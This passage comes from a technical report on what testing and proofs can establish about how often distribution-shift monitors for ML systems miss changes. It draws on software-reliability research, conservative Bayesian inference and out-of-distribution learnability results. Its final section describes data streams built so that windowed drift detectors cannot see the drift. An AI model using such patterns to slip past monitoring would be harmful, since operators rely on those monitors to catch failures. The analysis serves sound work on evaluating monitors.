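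An operator would want to know how likely the monitor is to miss the next new kind of shift. To estimate that, each kind of shift has to count as one trial, however many times it was tested. The main text of the paper has three: nightfall, the tilted camera and the white strips on the docking target. Even if someone had drawn these three at random from all the shifts a robot might meet, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 63%. Running each of them a million times would not lower it. Suppose the monitor always catches 40% of all shifts and never catches the other 60%. Three random draws would all come from the first group 6.4% of the time, and every repetition would then succeed (own arithmetic).

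The tests in the appendix lower the bound somewhat. Counting each corruption once and adding a test that switches from white wines to red gives 19 shifts and a bound of 15%. Counting the corruptions separately for the two photograph collections gives 34 shifts and a bound of 8%. Both bounds (own arithmetic) again assume that the shifts were drawn at random.

### Chosen shifts

Luo and colleagues picked nightfall and the tilted camera as changes that matter for safety, and checked that both make the plane run off the runway. That is a sensible way to choose a demonstration, but it is not a random draw. The bound takes (1 − q)^n as the probability of a clean record, which is correct only if each test is a random draw from the population that q describes. Hand-picked shifts are not drawn from any such population, so the record gives no bound on the miss rate for other shifts, and even the 63%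 figure does not apply.

The choice could bias the result in either direction. Shifts that make a vision system fail are probably large, which would tend to make them easy to detect. But the standard set of corruptions includes JPEG compression, which Luo and colleagues describe as very hard to see in such small photographs. The monitor would also miss at least 54% of shifts like the fivefold increase in foggy mornings discussed earlier. If one shift in five were of this kind, the overall miss rate would be at least 11%, but tests restricted to the easier four-fifths might never show a miss (own arithmetic).

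Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insist that test cases can predict reliability only if they are statistically representative of the inputs in real use. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system can fail often at one site and rarely at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

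### Tuning and deadlines

A clean record is weaker evidence if the developers adjusted the monitor on the same tests. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a monitor, each of which misses a certain shift 10% of the time. They test each version 30 times and publish the one with the best record. A single version has a 4% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has one is 58%. The team would then falsely claim a miss rate below 9.5%. If they divide the 5% chance of error by 20 to account for the 20 versions, the bound after 30 clean tests rises to 18% (own arithmetic). Testing the chosen version again on fresh data is simpler and usually better.

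Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and network structure on the two aircraft shifts, though they don't say that they chose the final settings this way. The mean delay stayed between 13.4 and 17.1 steps at nightfall and between 19.3 and 25.1 steps for the camera. The delay varied so little that a lucky choice of settings can hardly explain the clean record. The whole design took shape around gradual changes in pictures, which could still matter. That would not affect the result for nightfall, but it is a reason not to expect the same result elsewhere.

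When a test reveals a miss and the developers fix the monitor, the earlier successes are results for the old version. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same situation in ordinary software, where a fix can introduce a new fault. They conclude that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

The number of misses also depends on how long each trial runs. The nightfall trials ran for up to 361 steps, the camera trials for 200 and the photograph trials for 500. The monitor took 312.6 steps on average to detect JPEG compression of CIFAR-100 pictures, and it never missed. For the average to be that high, at least 38 of the 100 trials must have taken more than 200 steps, so they would have been misses if the trials had stopped at 200 steps, as the camera trials did (own arithmetic).

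The nightfall result holds up well under a stricter deadline, which requires an alert before the plane starts to fail consistently at about 6:20pm, roughly run 96. No alert can come before step 13, and the average was 14.45, so the 100 trials together took only 145 steps more than the minimum. A single alert after run 96 would account for more than half of those, so at most one alert came that late. Even with one such miss, the upper bound on the miss rate for that evening would be 4.7% (own arithmetic).

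A long test can hide misses by monitors that restart their score. A monitor that raises a false alarm on average once every 10,000 observations would probably alert during a test of 50,000, even if it could not detect the shift at all. An evaluator who counts any alert as a detection would then find almost no misses. The monitor of Luo and colleagues avoids this problem because its lifetime bound limits chance alerts to at most 1% of its successes.

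### The debate on software reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software have long studied what failure-free testing can establish. A monitor resembles the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something else goes wrong. Engineers rate such systems by their probability of failure on demand, and a monitor's miss rate is the same quantity if each shift counts as a demand. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines at the time never allowed anyone to assume a probability below 1 in 10,000 for software. Showing even that probability by testing alone would take 29,956 demands without a failure (own arithmetic).

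Aircraft requirements are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

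They then examine two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

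The second is redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two of them should almost never fail at the same moment. Butler and Finelli consider a case where simultaneous failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence predicts for a pair. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing none (own arithmetic), and the engineers would take that record as support for independence. Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption on less reliable programs. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts.

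People can make the same mistake with monitors. Someone who runs two monitors, each with a miss rate of at most 3%, might multiply the rates and expect both monitors to miss a shift less than 0.1% of the time. But a shift too subtle for one monitor may well be too subtle for the other, and then the rate at which both miss could be as high as 3%.

Littlewood and Strigini reach similar conclusions with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a stated belief and updates it with data. They show that if an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t hours without failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. On this basis, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program a 50% chance of running for a billion more.

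A strong prior opinion shortens the testing, but then the opinion does most of the work. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the testers have only 1,000. They conclude that the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. Their formula for the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean ones is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

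where a and b describe the prior belief. With a = 1, the median is b + t₀. The observer must therefore begin with a median of 999,000 hours, and the tests supply the last 1,000 (own arithmetic).

They also give a rule for a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. If we start from ignorance, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the three shifts in the main text of Luo and colleagues, the rule gives an 80% chance of catching a fourth (own arithmetic). Like the 63% bound, this figure assumes that the fourth shift comes from the same population as the first three.

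Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculate that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than this benchmark (own arithmetic). Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before the cars go on sale.

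Despite these results, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Monitors seem to be among the easier cases in terms of the number of runs required, because a monitor that serves as a second line of defence doesn't need a miss rate of one in a billion. Simulating 299 evenings is easy, but finding 299 different shifts that represent what the system will encounter is much harder.

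### Conservative Bayesian inference

The dispute over priors led to a compromise. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) assume that expert judgment will always play a part in such claims. But experts rarely have a complete prior distribution in mind. They may only be able to say something like "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001", an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). Many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference updates all of them on the data and takes the most pessimistic conclusion.

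Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the operator wants to know whether it is within a limit of 1%. The monitor then passes 100 independent, representative tests without a miss. The most pessimistic prior puts 90% probability on a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest the expert's statement allows, and 10% on a rate just above 1%, where a clean record is most likely if the limit is exceeded. The probability of a clean record is 0.905 at the first rate and 0.366 at the second, a ratio of 2.47. The odds that the miss rate is within the limit therefore rise from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1, which raises confidence from 90% to 95.7%.

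The factor of 2.47 is the same for every expert who names these two levels, so the answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Confidence before the tests that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence after 100 clean tests that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 95.7% |

(The example and the table are this report's own calculations.) Most of the 95.7% comes from the expert's statement. If the expert had only been "90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%", the tests would not have raised that confidence. The worst prior consistent with that statement puts 90% of the probability on a miss rate of 1% and 10% on a rate just above it, and no number of tests without a miss could distinguish the two rates.

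The tests contribute more to other claims, such as the probability that the monitor misses the next shift. For the first expert, the most pessimistic value before any tests is 10.1%, because the remaining 10% of the prior probability could sit on a monitor that misses every shift. After 100 clean tests, that value falls to 0.14%, and the most pessimistic prior now puts the 10% at a miss rate of about 1.1% (own arithmetic). Clean tests are therefore good at ruling out a terrible monitor, but they do little to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one.

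*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) argues that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. In the worked example, one miss in the 100 tests would reduce confidence in the 1% claim to zero, because the worst prior would then put the 90% on a monitor that never misses, and the miss would rule that monitor out (own arithmetic). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, notes that earlier versions only handled tests without failures, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. It extends the calculation to records that contain failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests that may not be independent.

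Some statisticians object to the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" by using everything one knows to form the prior and reporting the whole range of uncertainty, partly because conservative figures can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose one monitor has no misses in 100 tests and another has 10 misses in 1,000. Their upper bounds are 3.0% and 1.7% (own arithmetic), so an operator who compares bounds would pick the second. But the second almost certainly has a miss rate of around 1%, while the first may never miss.

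The objection is fair when someone has real knowledge to put into the prior. For a shift monitor, 90% confidence in a miss rate of 0.1% is hard to justify, and the fog calculation is evidence against it in this case. Neither approach solves the problem of chosen tests, because both treat the tests as draws from the shifts that the monitor will meet. If they are not, the factor of 2.47 is wrong as well.

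### The case for testing

Even so, a test has the advantage of running the monitor as built, with its retraining, its reused held-back pictures and any bugs in the code. A proof covers a mathematical description of the monitor, which can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about proofs of software, and also warn that the proofs themselves may contain errors. The lemma behind the monitor's false-alarm guarantee is a small example, because its stated condition is too weak. If that gap had caused many false alarms, the 300 trials without a shift would probably have exposed it.

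The nightfall test deliberately differed from real use in one way. To produce the pictures, Luo and colleagues steered the simulated plane by its true position instead of the vision network's estimate. Otherwise the plane would have left the runway after dark, and a monitor could have raised the alarm just because the pictures showed hangars. Steering by the true position made the test harder for the monitor, but it also meant that no trial included a failing plane.

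Testing also requires no theory of the shift. The tests could be run without specifying how dusk changes the distribution of pictures or how quickly a small network learns to recognise the change. Any useful guarantee against misses would need assumptions about both.

Most importantly, a test can refute a claim. When Luo and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-100 photographs, the plain conformal martingale missed the change in 81 of 100 trials, and the version using network features missed it in 93. This refutes the claim that those monitors reliably detect changes in brightness, regardless of how the researchers chose the shift. Comparisons between monitors on the same shift are similarly reliable if the difference is large. At nightfall, a difference of 34 misses to none cannot reasonably be chance, but one miss to none easily could be. The results therefore do not show that the new monitor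 misses fewer nightfalls than the martingale on network features, although it does raise the alert sooner.

Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can disprove a model of very rare failures but can never confirm it. This limit is less severe for a monitor on one kind of shift, because a miss rate of 1% is high enough to test. A researcher could simulate 299 evenings drawn from a year of weather records, and if the monitor missed none, the result would support a 1% bound on its miss rate for evenings at that airport. Doing the same for shifts in general would require a list, which nobody has, of everything that might change and the probability of each change.

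## Can any monitor be guaranteed to catch every shift?

No useful proof about misses can cover all possible shifts at once and so avoid the need to list them. A monitor has to respond to the same data in the same way, whatever produced them, and some shifts produce almost the same data as no shift. The false-alarm proof of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, covers every distribution that stays the same.

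### The two-distribution bound

Suppose the monitor sees n observations before its deadline. Let P be the distribution of the whole sample without the shift and Q its distribution with the shift. The monitor alerts for some set A of possible samples, so its false-alarm probability is P(A) and its power is Q(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) can't be larger than the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is the largest such difference for any event. If the false-alarm probability is at most α, then

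power ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works. A better network or betting strategy only changes the set A. The same bound holds for a monitor that uses random numbers, because those numbers have the same distribution with and without the shift.

For example, let each observation be a brightness reading from a normal distribution, and let the shift raise the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. For a single reading, the distance between the original and shifted distributions is only 0.04. With 100 readings, the average contains all the information about the shift. Its standard deviation is a tenth of a single reading's, so the shift moves its mean by one of its own standard deviations. The distance between two normal distributions one standard deviation apart is 0.383. With α = 5%, power is therefore at most 43%, so every monitor misses this shift at least 57% of the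 time (own arithmetic).

The true limit is even lower. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) gives the exact best power for the normal case. Here it is 26% for a test for increases only and 17% for an unbiased test for both increases and decreases (own arithmetic).

With 10,000 readings, the best test almost never misses this particular shift. But a shift of 0.01 standard deviations is then as hard to detect as the larger one was with 100 readings, and so is a shift of 0.001 standard deviations with a million readings. Whatever the sample size, some shift is so small that the power is barely above α. A monitor with a 1% cap on false alarms therefore can't have a proved miss rate below 99% that holds for every shift. A monitor that always alerts has no misses, but its false-alarm probability is 100%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% for every shift requires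 a false-alarm probability of at least 90%.

A shift can also be small because it affects very few inputs. Suppose it replaces one picture in a million with a picture of an obstacle new to the network. The chance that 1,000 pictures include at least one of these is 0.1%, so no monitor that checks 1,000 pictures can have power more than 0.1 percentage points above α (own arithmetic). The shift could still be serious for an aircraft that meets the obstacle.

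These limits are compatible with textbook results that many tests are consistent, which means that their power against any fixed shift approaches 100% as the sample grows. *Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 3* (2026) proves this for a test that adds up the gaps between observed and expected counts when there are finitely many possible outcomes. The total grows in proportion to the sample size under a shift, but only in proportion to the square root of the sample size without one. The sample size needed to detect a shift depends on the shift, and an operator with a deadline needs a single sample size, but none is sufficient for all shifts.

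### Large shifts can escape too

Limiting the guarantee to large shifts is not enough either, even when "large" means a distance of at least 1/2 between the old and new distributions of a single observation.

Imagine a system with a trillion (10^12) possible inputs, all equally likely. The shift removes a random half of them and makes the other half twice as likely. The distance is 1/2, because the removed inputs had a total probability of 1/2 and now have none. The monitor knows the original distribution exactly and sees 1,000 inputs.

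If no input appears twice, the sample contains no information about the shift. Before the shift, every sequence of 1,000 different inputs is equally likely. After it, the same is true on average over all the halves that could have disappeared, because every input is equally likely to have stayed. The 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and after the shift each pair has a one in 500 billion chance of matching, so the chance of any repeat is about one in a million. Average power can therefore exceed α by at most about one in a million (own arithmetic).

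This is an average, and the removal of some halves is easy to detect. If the removed half contained all the dark pictures, a brightness monitor would detect the change at once. But when a random half is removed, the share of bright pictures typically changes from 50% to something like 50.00005% (own arithmetic). The same is true of any other feature that half the inputs have, provided the designer chooses it in advance.

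The same is true of the system's mistakes. If the system is wrong on 10% of inputs, it will still be wrong on almost exactly 10% after a typical removal, so this shift is usually harmless. It would be harmful if it instead doubled the probability of exactly the inputs the system gets wrong, which would raise the error rate to 20%. If nobody knows which inputs those are, and they could be any 10%, a monitor that receives 1,000 inputs without the correct labels still has an average power within one in a million of α. With the labels, it would find about 200 errors instead of 100 and would almost certainly detect the shift (own arithmetic).

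In practice, monitors know the reference distribution only from examples, which makes shifts harder to detect. Suppose the normal inputs are a random half of the trillion, and the shift replaces them with the other half. The two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. But a monitor given 1,000 reference inputs and 1,000 new ones will almost certainly see no repeats, with or without the shift, so its average power exceeds α by at most about four in a million (own arithmetic).

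With enough data, repeated inputs do become useful for detecting shifts. If the monitor knows that all trillion inputs were originally equally likely, it should expect about 8 repeated pairs among 4 million inputs without the shift and 16 after half of the possible inputs are removed. A monitor that alerts at 14 or more would have a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 73% chance of detecting the shift. Every other shift with a distance of at least 1/2 also at least doubles the expected number of repeats, so a guarantee against all of them is possible with several million observations (own arithmetic). This would not help with photographs, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions and two exposures of the same scene will normally differ in at least one pixel.

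### Sample size and the number of directions

*Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* (Barron, 1989) makes the link between sample size and the number of possible observations precise. It divides the possible observations into bins and considers every shift that changes the bin probabilities by at least a fixed total amount. Some tests have error probabilities that fall exponentially for all these shifts at once if the number of bins that matter grows in proportion to the sample size, but no test does if it grows faster. Tests can still have some power without exponentially small errors. For example, the repeat counter above has 73% power with only 4 million observations for a trillion bins.

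Barron's positive result suggests a practical design. An operator with 1,000 pictures could sort them into a few dozen bins by brightness and contrast, and get a guarantee of catching any shift that moves enough pictures between bins. The monitor can't detect changes within a bin.

Janssen's paper explains why a designer has to make such a choice. Imagine that each observation is a long list of independent measurements, all with a standard deviation of 1, and that a shift moves the mean of just one of them. For each measurement, take the amount by which the monitor's power exceeds α when that one shifts, and square it. Janssen proves that the sum of these squares is at most

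α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

where K is the size of the shift in standard deviations times the square root of the number of observations. The total doesn't depend on how many measurements there are. A monitor can spend it on a few of them or spread it thinly.

A hypothetical camera has a million pixels, treated here as independent although real pixels are not. If one pixel brightens by 0.3 standard deviations and the designer knows which one to watch, a monitor can detect the change from 100 pictures with 91% probability at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If any pixel could be the one that brightens, every possible monitor with the same number of pictures and false-alarm rate has at least one pixel for which that probability is at most 7% (own arithmetic).

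Watching a single number doesn't avoid the problem, since Janssen mainly studies tests of whether single numbers follow a given distribution. A distribution curve can move sideways, widen, lean to one side, or change in infinitely many finer ways, and each independent way counts as a direction. He shows that every test has power close to α for all shifts up to a given size, except those involving some finite set of directions. This holds at every sample size if the shifts shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common general-purpose choice, is roughly most sensitive to changes in the median. Janssen recommends finding out which changes a test detects best and matching them to the experiment. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) calls a version of his result well known.

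*Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity* (Inglot and Ledwina, 1996) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about tests that use the data to decide how many directions to examine. It shows that these tests are asymptotically as efficient as the best possible test against a large set of shifts, and calls them true omnibus tests. Janssen replies that this efficiency relies on letting the false-alarm probability go to zero as the sample grows, and on shifts that shrink more slowly than 1/√n. With a fixed false-alarm probability and shifts at the edge of what is detectable, an adaptive test has the same total sensitivity to divide among directions as any other test. Both results are correct, but Janssen's conditions seem closer to those of an operator with a fixed false-alarm limit and a deadline.

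### Judging one input at a time

Out-of-distribution detection, a separate line of research, tests whether a single input comes from the reference distribution. This suits a system that should refuse to classify a strange picture, but monitoring a stream is a different problem. In the brightness example, the best test has a power of 6% with one reading and almost 100% with 10,000 (own arithmetic). Impossibility results for single inputs therefore don't automatically apply to monitors that combine many observations.

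Image models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training pictures. Many researchers responded with new scores for detecting foreign inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score can detect every shift. If different inputs can have the same score, some shift changes the inputs but leaves the distribution of scores exactly as it was. The detector is then just as likely to flag a shifted input as a normal one.

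Their example uses each input's probability as its score. If several inputs are equally likely, a shift can move all their probability onto a few of them without changing any scores. Removing half of the trillion inputs is such a shift, because they all have the same score. A stream monitor that keeps only these scores would never detect the removal, but one that keeps the inputs could eventually detect it by counting repeats.

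Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector can learn the task from normal examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest error possible for its type of classifier. This has to happen at a known rate for every combination of normal and foreign distributions under consideration. Let π be the share of foreign inputs after deployment. A necessary condition is that for every π

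lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on normal inputs + π × lowest error on foreign inputs

In other words, a single classifier must be able to do both jobs as well as two specialists could do them separately.

Overlap between the two distributions can break the condition. Suppose 5% of normal pictures are foggy, all foreign pictures are foggy, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. A classifier that accepts everything makes no errors on normal pictures, and one that rejects everything makes none on foreign pictures, so the right side of the equation is zero. But any single classifier must either accept or reject foggy pictures. Accepting them is better if π is below 4.8%, and rejecting them is better if π is above that (own arithmetic). The training examples are all normal and look the same for any π, so the learner can't determine which choice is better.

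Fang and colleagues prove that no type of classifier that can both accept and reject inputs can learn out-of-distribution detection over all possible distributions. The task can still be unlearnable when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. Without overlap, standard neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital pictures form a finite set, but this is of limited help. In the example with two separate halves, a detector that has seen 1,000 normal inputs has seen one in every 500 million of them (own arithmetic), and it can only guess about the rest. Fang and colleagues also prove more practical positive results. If there are only finitely many candidates for the normal distribution, they show that detection is learnable exactly when, for each candidate, some classifier comes close to the lowest error on normal inputs and on every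 possible foreign distribution at the same time. They also show that, with a suitable type of classifier, detection is learnable when foreign inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from normal ones. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suspected that the definition of learnability was too strict because it requires one number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution. They also considered a weaker definition, under which a detector may need more examples for some distributions than for others but always succeeds given enough of them.

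| Assumptions about normal and foreign inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width between them | Yes | If the normal inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | If the normal inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
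| The same, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The "No" entries mean that no method works for every distribution meeting the assumptions. The first disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The reason is similar to the problem with the two halves. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing inputs into normal and foreign, and a detector cautious enough for all of them would reject too many normal inputs.

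If a gap separates normal inputs from foreign ones, a simple detector works: it accepts every input within the gap's width of a normal example and rejects the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as examples accumulate. But if the number of examples must be fixed in advance, that number can be enormous. If the normal region is ten gap-widths across, covering it might take around 100 examples in two dimensions but 10^20 in twenty (own arithmetic).

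### Do such shifts happen?

Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors often do well on real benchmarks despite the theory, and suggest this is because real data have helpful properties or because the tests use "average-case" samples. Zhang and colleagues argue that even an infinite supply of CIFAR-10 pictures would not include a house number, so they attribute the observed failures to errors in the models rather than to overlap between the distributions. Luo and colleagues also consider shifts designed to evade a monitor unlikely in practice.

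This reply has a lot of merit, because no natural process removes a random half of all possible pictures. Dusk darkens nearly all pictures, and a knocked camera tilts every one. Physical causes tend to change many inputs in the same way, so a monitor can learn the change from a few examples and recognise it in others.

But an average-case result depends on which shifts are averaged over. The removed-half calculation already averages over all possible halves, and the result is hopeless. The reply works only if real shifts are, on average, much easier to detect than those. They very probably are, but nobody has measured how much easier. Ordinary shifts can also be hard to detect. The fivefold increase in foggy mornings involves no adversary and no trillion inputs, yet the monitor of Luo and colleagues would miss it more often than not.

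### What restores a guarantee

A guarantee against missed shifts is possible if the designer excludes enough shifts from it. Every such guarantee must set a minimum shift size, because of the two-distribution bound, and restrict the shift's form.

The most direct restriction is to assume that the shift belongs to a known family. If the only possible change is an increase in mean brightness of at least 0.1 standard deviations, about 1,080 independent readings are enough to limit both false alarms and misses to 5%. The family can be large. In the million-pixel example, 120 pictures give 95% power to detect a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one known pixel. A monitor that watches every pixel separately, with a millionth of the false-alarm allowance for each, needs about 540 pictures for the same power (own arithmetic).

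Limiting the number of directions also works if the shift can be any combination of them, but it requires more observations. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, shows that the smallest shift a test can reliably detect in all combinations of d directions grows in proportion to d^(1/4). Detecting a shift of the same overall size therefore takes about √d times as many observations as for one direction, or 1,000 times as many for a million directions (own arithmetic). The required number of observations grows without limit as directions are added.

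Smoothness limits the number of directions indirectly. If similar inputs must have similar probabilities, a shift can't remove one picture and keep its near-identical neighbour. It has to change whole regions, which a moderate number of bins will reveal. *Adaptive goodness-of-fit tests in a density model* constructs tests with a prescribed power against classes of smooth distributions that differ enough from the reference. With many dimensions, though, even a coarse grid has too many bins. Dividing each of ten measurements into ten intervals gives 10 billion bins.

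Test results can't establish any of these assumptions on their own. Smoothness is the clearest case. A uniform distribution over all trillion inputs is as smooth as possible and one over a random half is as jagged as possible, yet the earlier calculation shows that 1,000 observations aren't enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a clean record on nightfall and tilted cameras is evidence about how the monitor responds to those changes, but the known-family assumption also requires that no other kind of change will occur, which running the monitor doesn't test.

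The support has to come from knowledge of the system and its surroundings. All the proven miss bounds start from some assumption of this sort. For the taxiing aircraft, an engineer might argue that daylight affects the pictures only through the sun's position, cloud and haze. That would reduce the possible changes across millions of pixels to a few directions, which might allow a useful guarantee for changes in daylight, though not for other changes such as a cracked lens.

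## Which shifts might a monitor tested on chosen cases miss?

Luo and colleagues tested their monitor on shifts that changed nearly every picture and lasted until the end of the trial, and most of these shifts were sudden or fast. A monitor that detects all such shifts can still miss one that affects only some pictures, ends early or develops slowly. It can also miss a shift in something it doesn't measure.

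### Changes outside the monitor's data

When the clinic in the earlier example changes its threshold for hypertension, the distribution of patients' readings stays the same. A monitor that receives only those readings is therefore as likely to alert as before. Its power equals its false-alarm rate, whatever it computes and however many readings it receives. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of readings is zero, even if the distance between the old and new distributions of labeled data is large.

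Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried this on ten datasets. Their monitor checks prior-fitted networks, which are models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples, such a network predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to disagree with its original predictions on a new batch while still labelling a set of known examples correctly. These two aims conflict on normal data but tend not to on unfamiliar data, so the monitor raises an alarm when the retrained network does unusually well on the known examples.

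To simulate a change in how labels relate to inputs, the researchers swapped the test labels according to a fixed scheme and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by the probability that the monitor rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On nine datasets, this figure stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest types, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs as well.

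*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same result for a different monitor. Every indicator changed by exactly zero in both application areas. These experiments confirm that the code works, but their outcome was certain in advance because a program produces identical outputs from identical inputs.

In practice, a change in how labels relate to inputs often changes the inputs too, and a monitor can detect that change, as it did with the forest data. But accuracy can fall sharply while the inputs barely change. Tests on darkened pictures or tilted cameras can't show whether a monitor misses such shifts, because they all change the inputs.

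A change in how often each label occurs can also be hard to detect. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the mix of classes, their monitor scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets, but only 0.57 and 0.58 on data about bank marketing and hospital readmissions. In those two datasets, rows of different classes look much alike, so changing their proportions hardly changes the data as a whole.

### Harm and the size of a shift

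Nguyen and colleagues give an exact formula for the harm a shift does to a classifier:

loss of accuracy = average of (r − 1) × m

The average is over the original distribution, and r is how many times as common a case becomes. Because m is 1 for cases the model gets wrong and 0 for the rest, only the wrong cases contribute to the average. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of cases and a shift makes those cases six times as common. The error rate rises to 12%, although the total variation distance is only 0.10. A shift that only moves probability among the other 98% of cases can have a distance close to 0.98 and leave the accuracy unchanged (own arithmetic).

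They derive from the formula that the loss of accuracy is at most twice the distance. In fact, the loss is at most the distance itself, because "the model is wrong" is an event, and no event's probability can change by more than the distance. A shift that lowers accuracy by ten points must therefore have a distance of at least 0.10. But this is the distance for inputs and labels together. The distance for the inputs alone can be zero, as in the clinic, so a harmful shift may be too small for a monitor without labels to detect.

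The same paper proposes a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence, as an estimate of harm. It sorts shifts by whether the first signal indicates a change in the data and whether the second indicates harm. When confidence has dropped but the data appear normal, Nguyen and colleagues call this "silent harm", which they describe as theoretically possible but rare in practice. They reason that very unfamiliar rows tend to push the network towards a constant prediction, so the two signals should move together. The theorem behind this covers networks with one attention layer, while the networks they study have many, and they accept that this part of the argument is only a hypothesis.

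The detector that combines the signals alerts only if both cross their thresholds, so it misses silent harm by design. It also misses the swapped labels, which this scheme doesn't count as silent harm. The model's confidence depends only on the rows, so both signals stay near normal while accuracy collapses. Anyone who used low confidence to find dangerous cases would overlook the most damaging shifts in the paper.

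### Features and windows that hide a change

Other monitors receive the relevant data but discard the part that changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, mention detectors that test each feature separately and therefore miss changes in correlation. Suppose the left and right halves of a runway picture are each dark half the time. In the reference period they are always dark at the same time, but after a fault they vary independently. Testing each half separately detects no change, because each is still dark half the time, yet the distance between the two distributions is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

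A less obvious blind spot comes from the time windows that most detectors compare. Hinder and colleagues construct streams that mix two distributions P and Q in changing proportions:

D_t = f(t)P + (1 − f(t))Q

Drift occurs whenever P and Q differ and f changes over time. But if f has the same average over both windows in every pair the detector compares, the two windows always contain the same mixture, and no measure of the difference between them can reveal the drift, even with unlimited data.

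If two adjacent windows of length l slide forward together and their averages stay equal, f must change by the same amount from one window length to the next. Since f is a proportion between 0 and 1, it can't keep rising or falling by a fixed amount forever, so that amount must be zero. The undetected streams are therefore exactly those that repeat every l. Hinder and colleagues also work out which streams two other common designs miss.

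| Windows compared | Changes that stay undetected |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows of length l | Any pattern that repeats every l |
| A fixed reference window and a sliding window of length l | After the reference period, any pattern that repeats every l and has the same average as the reference |
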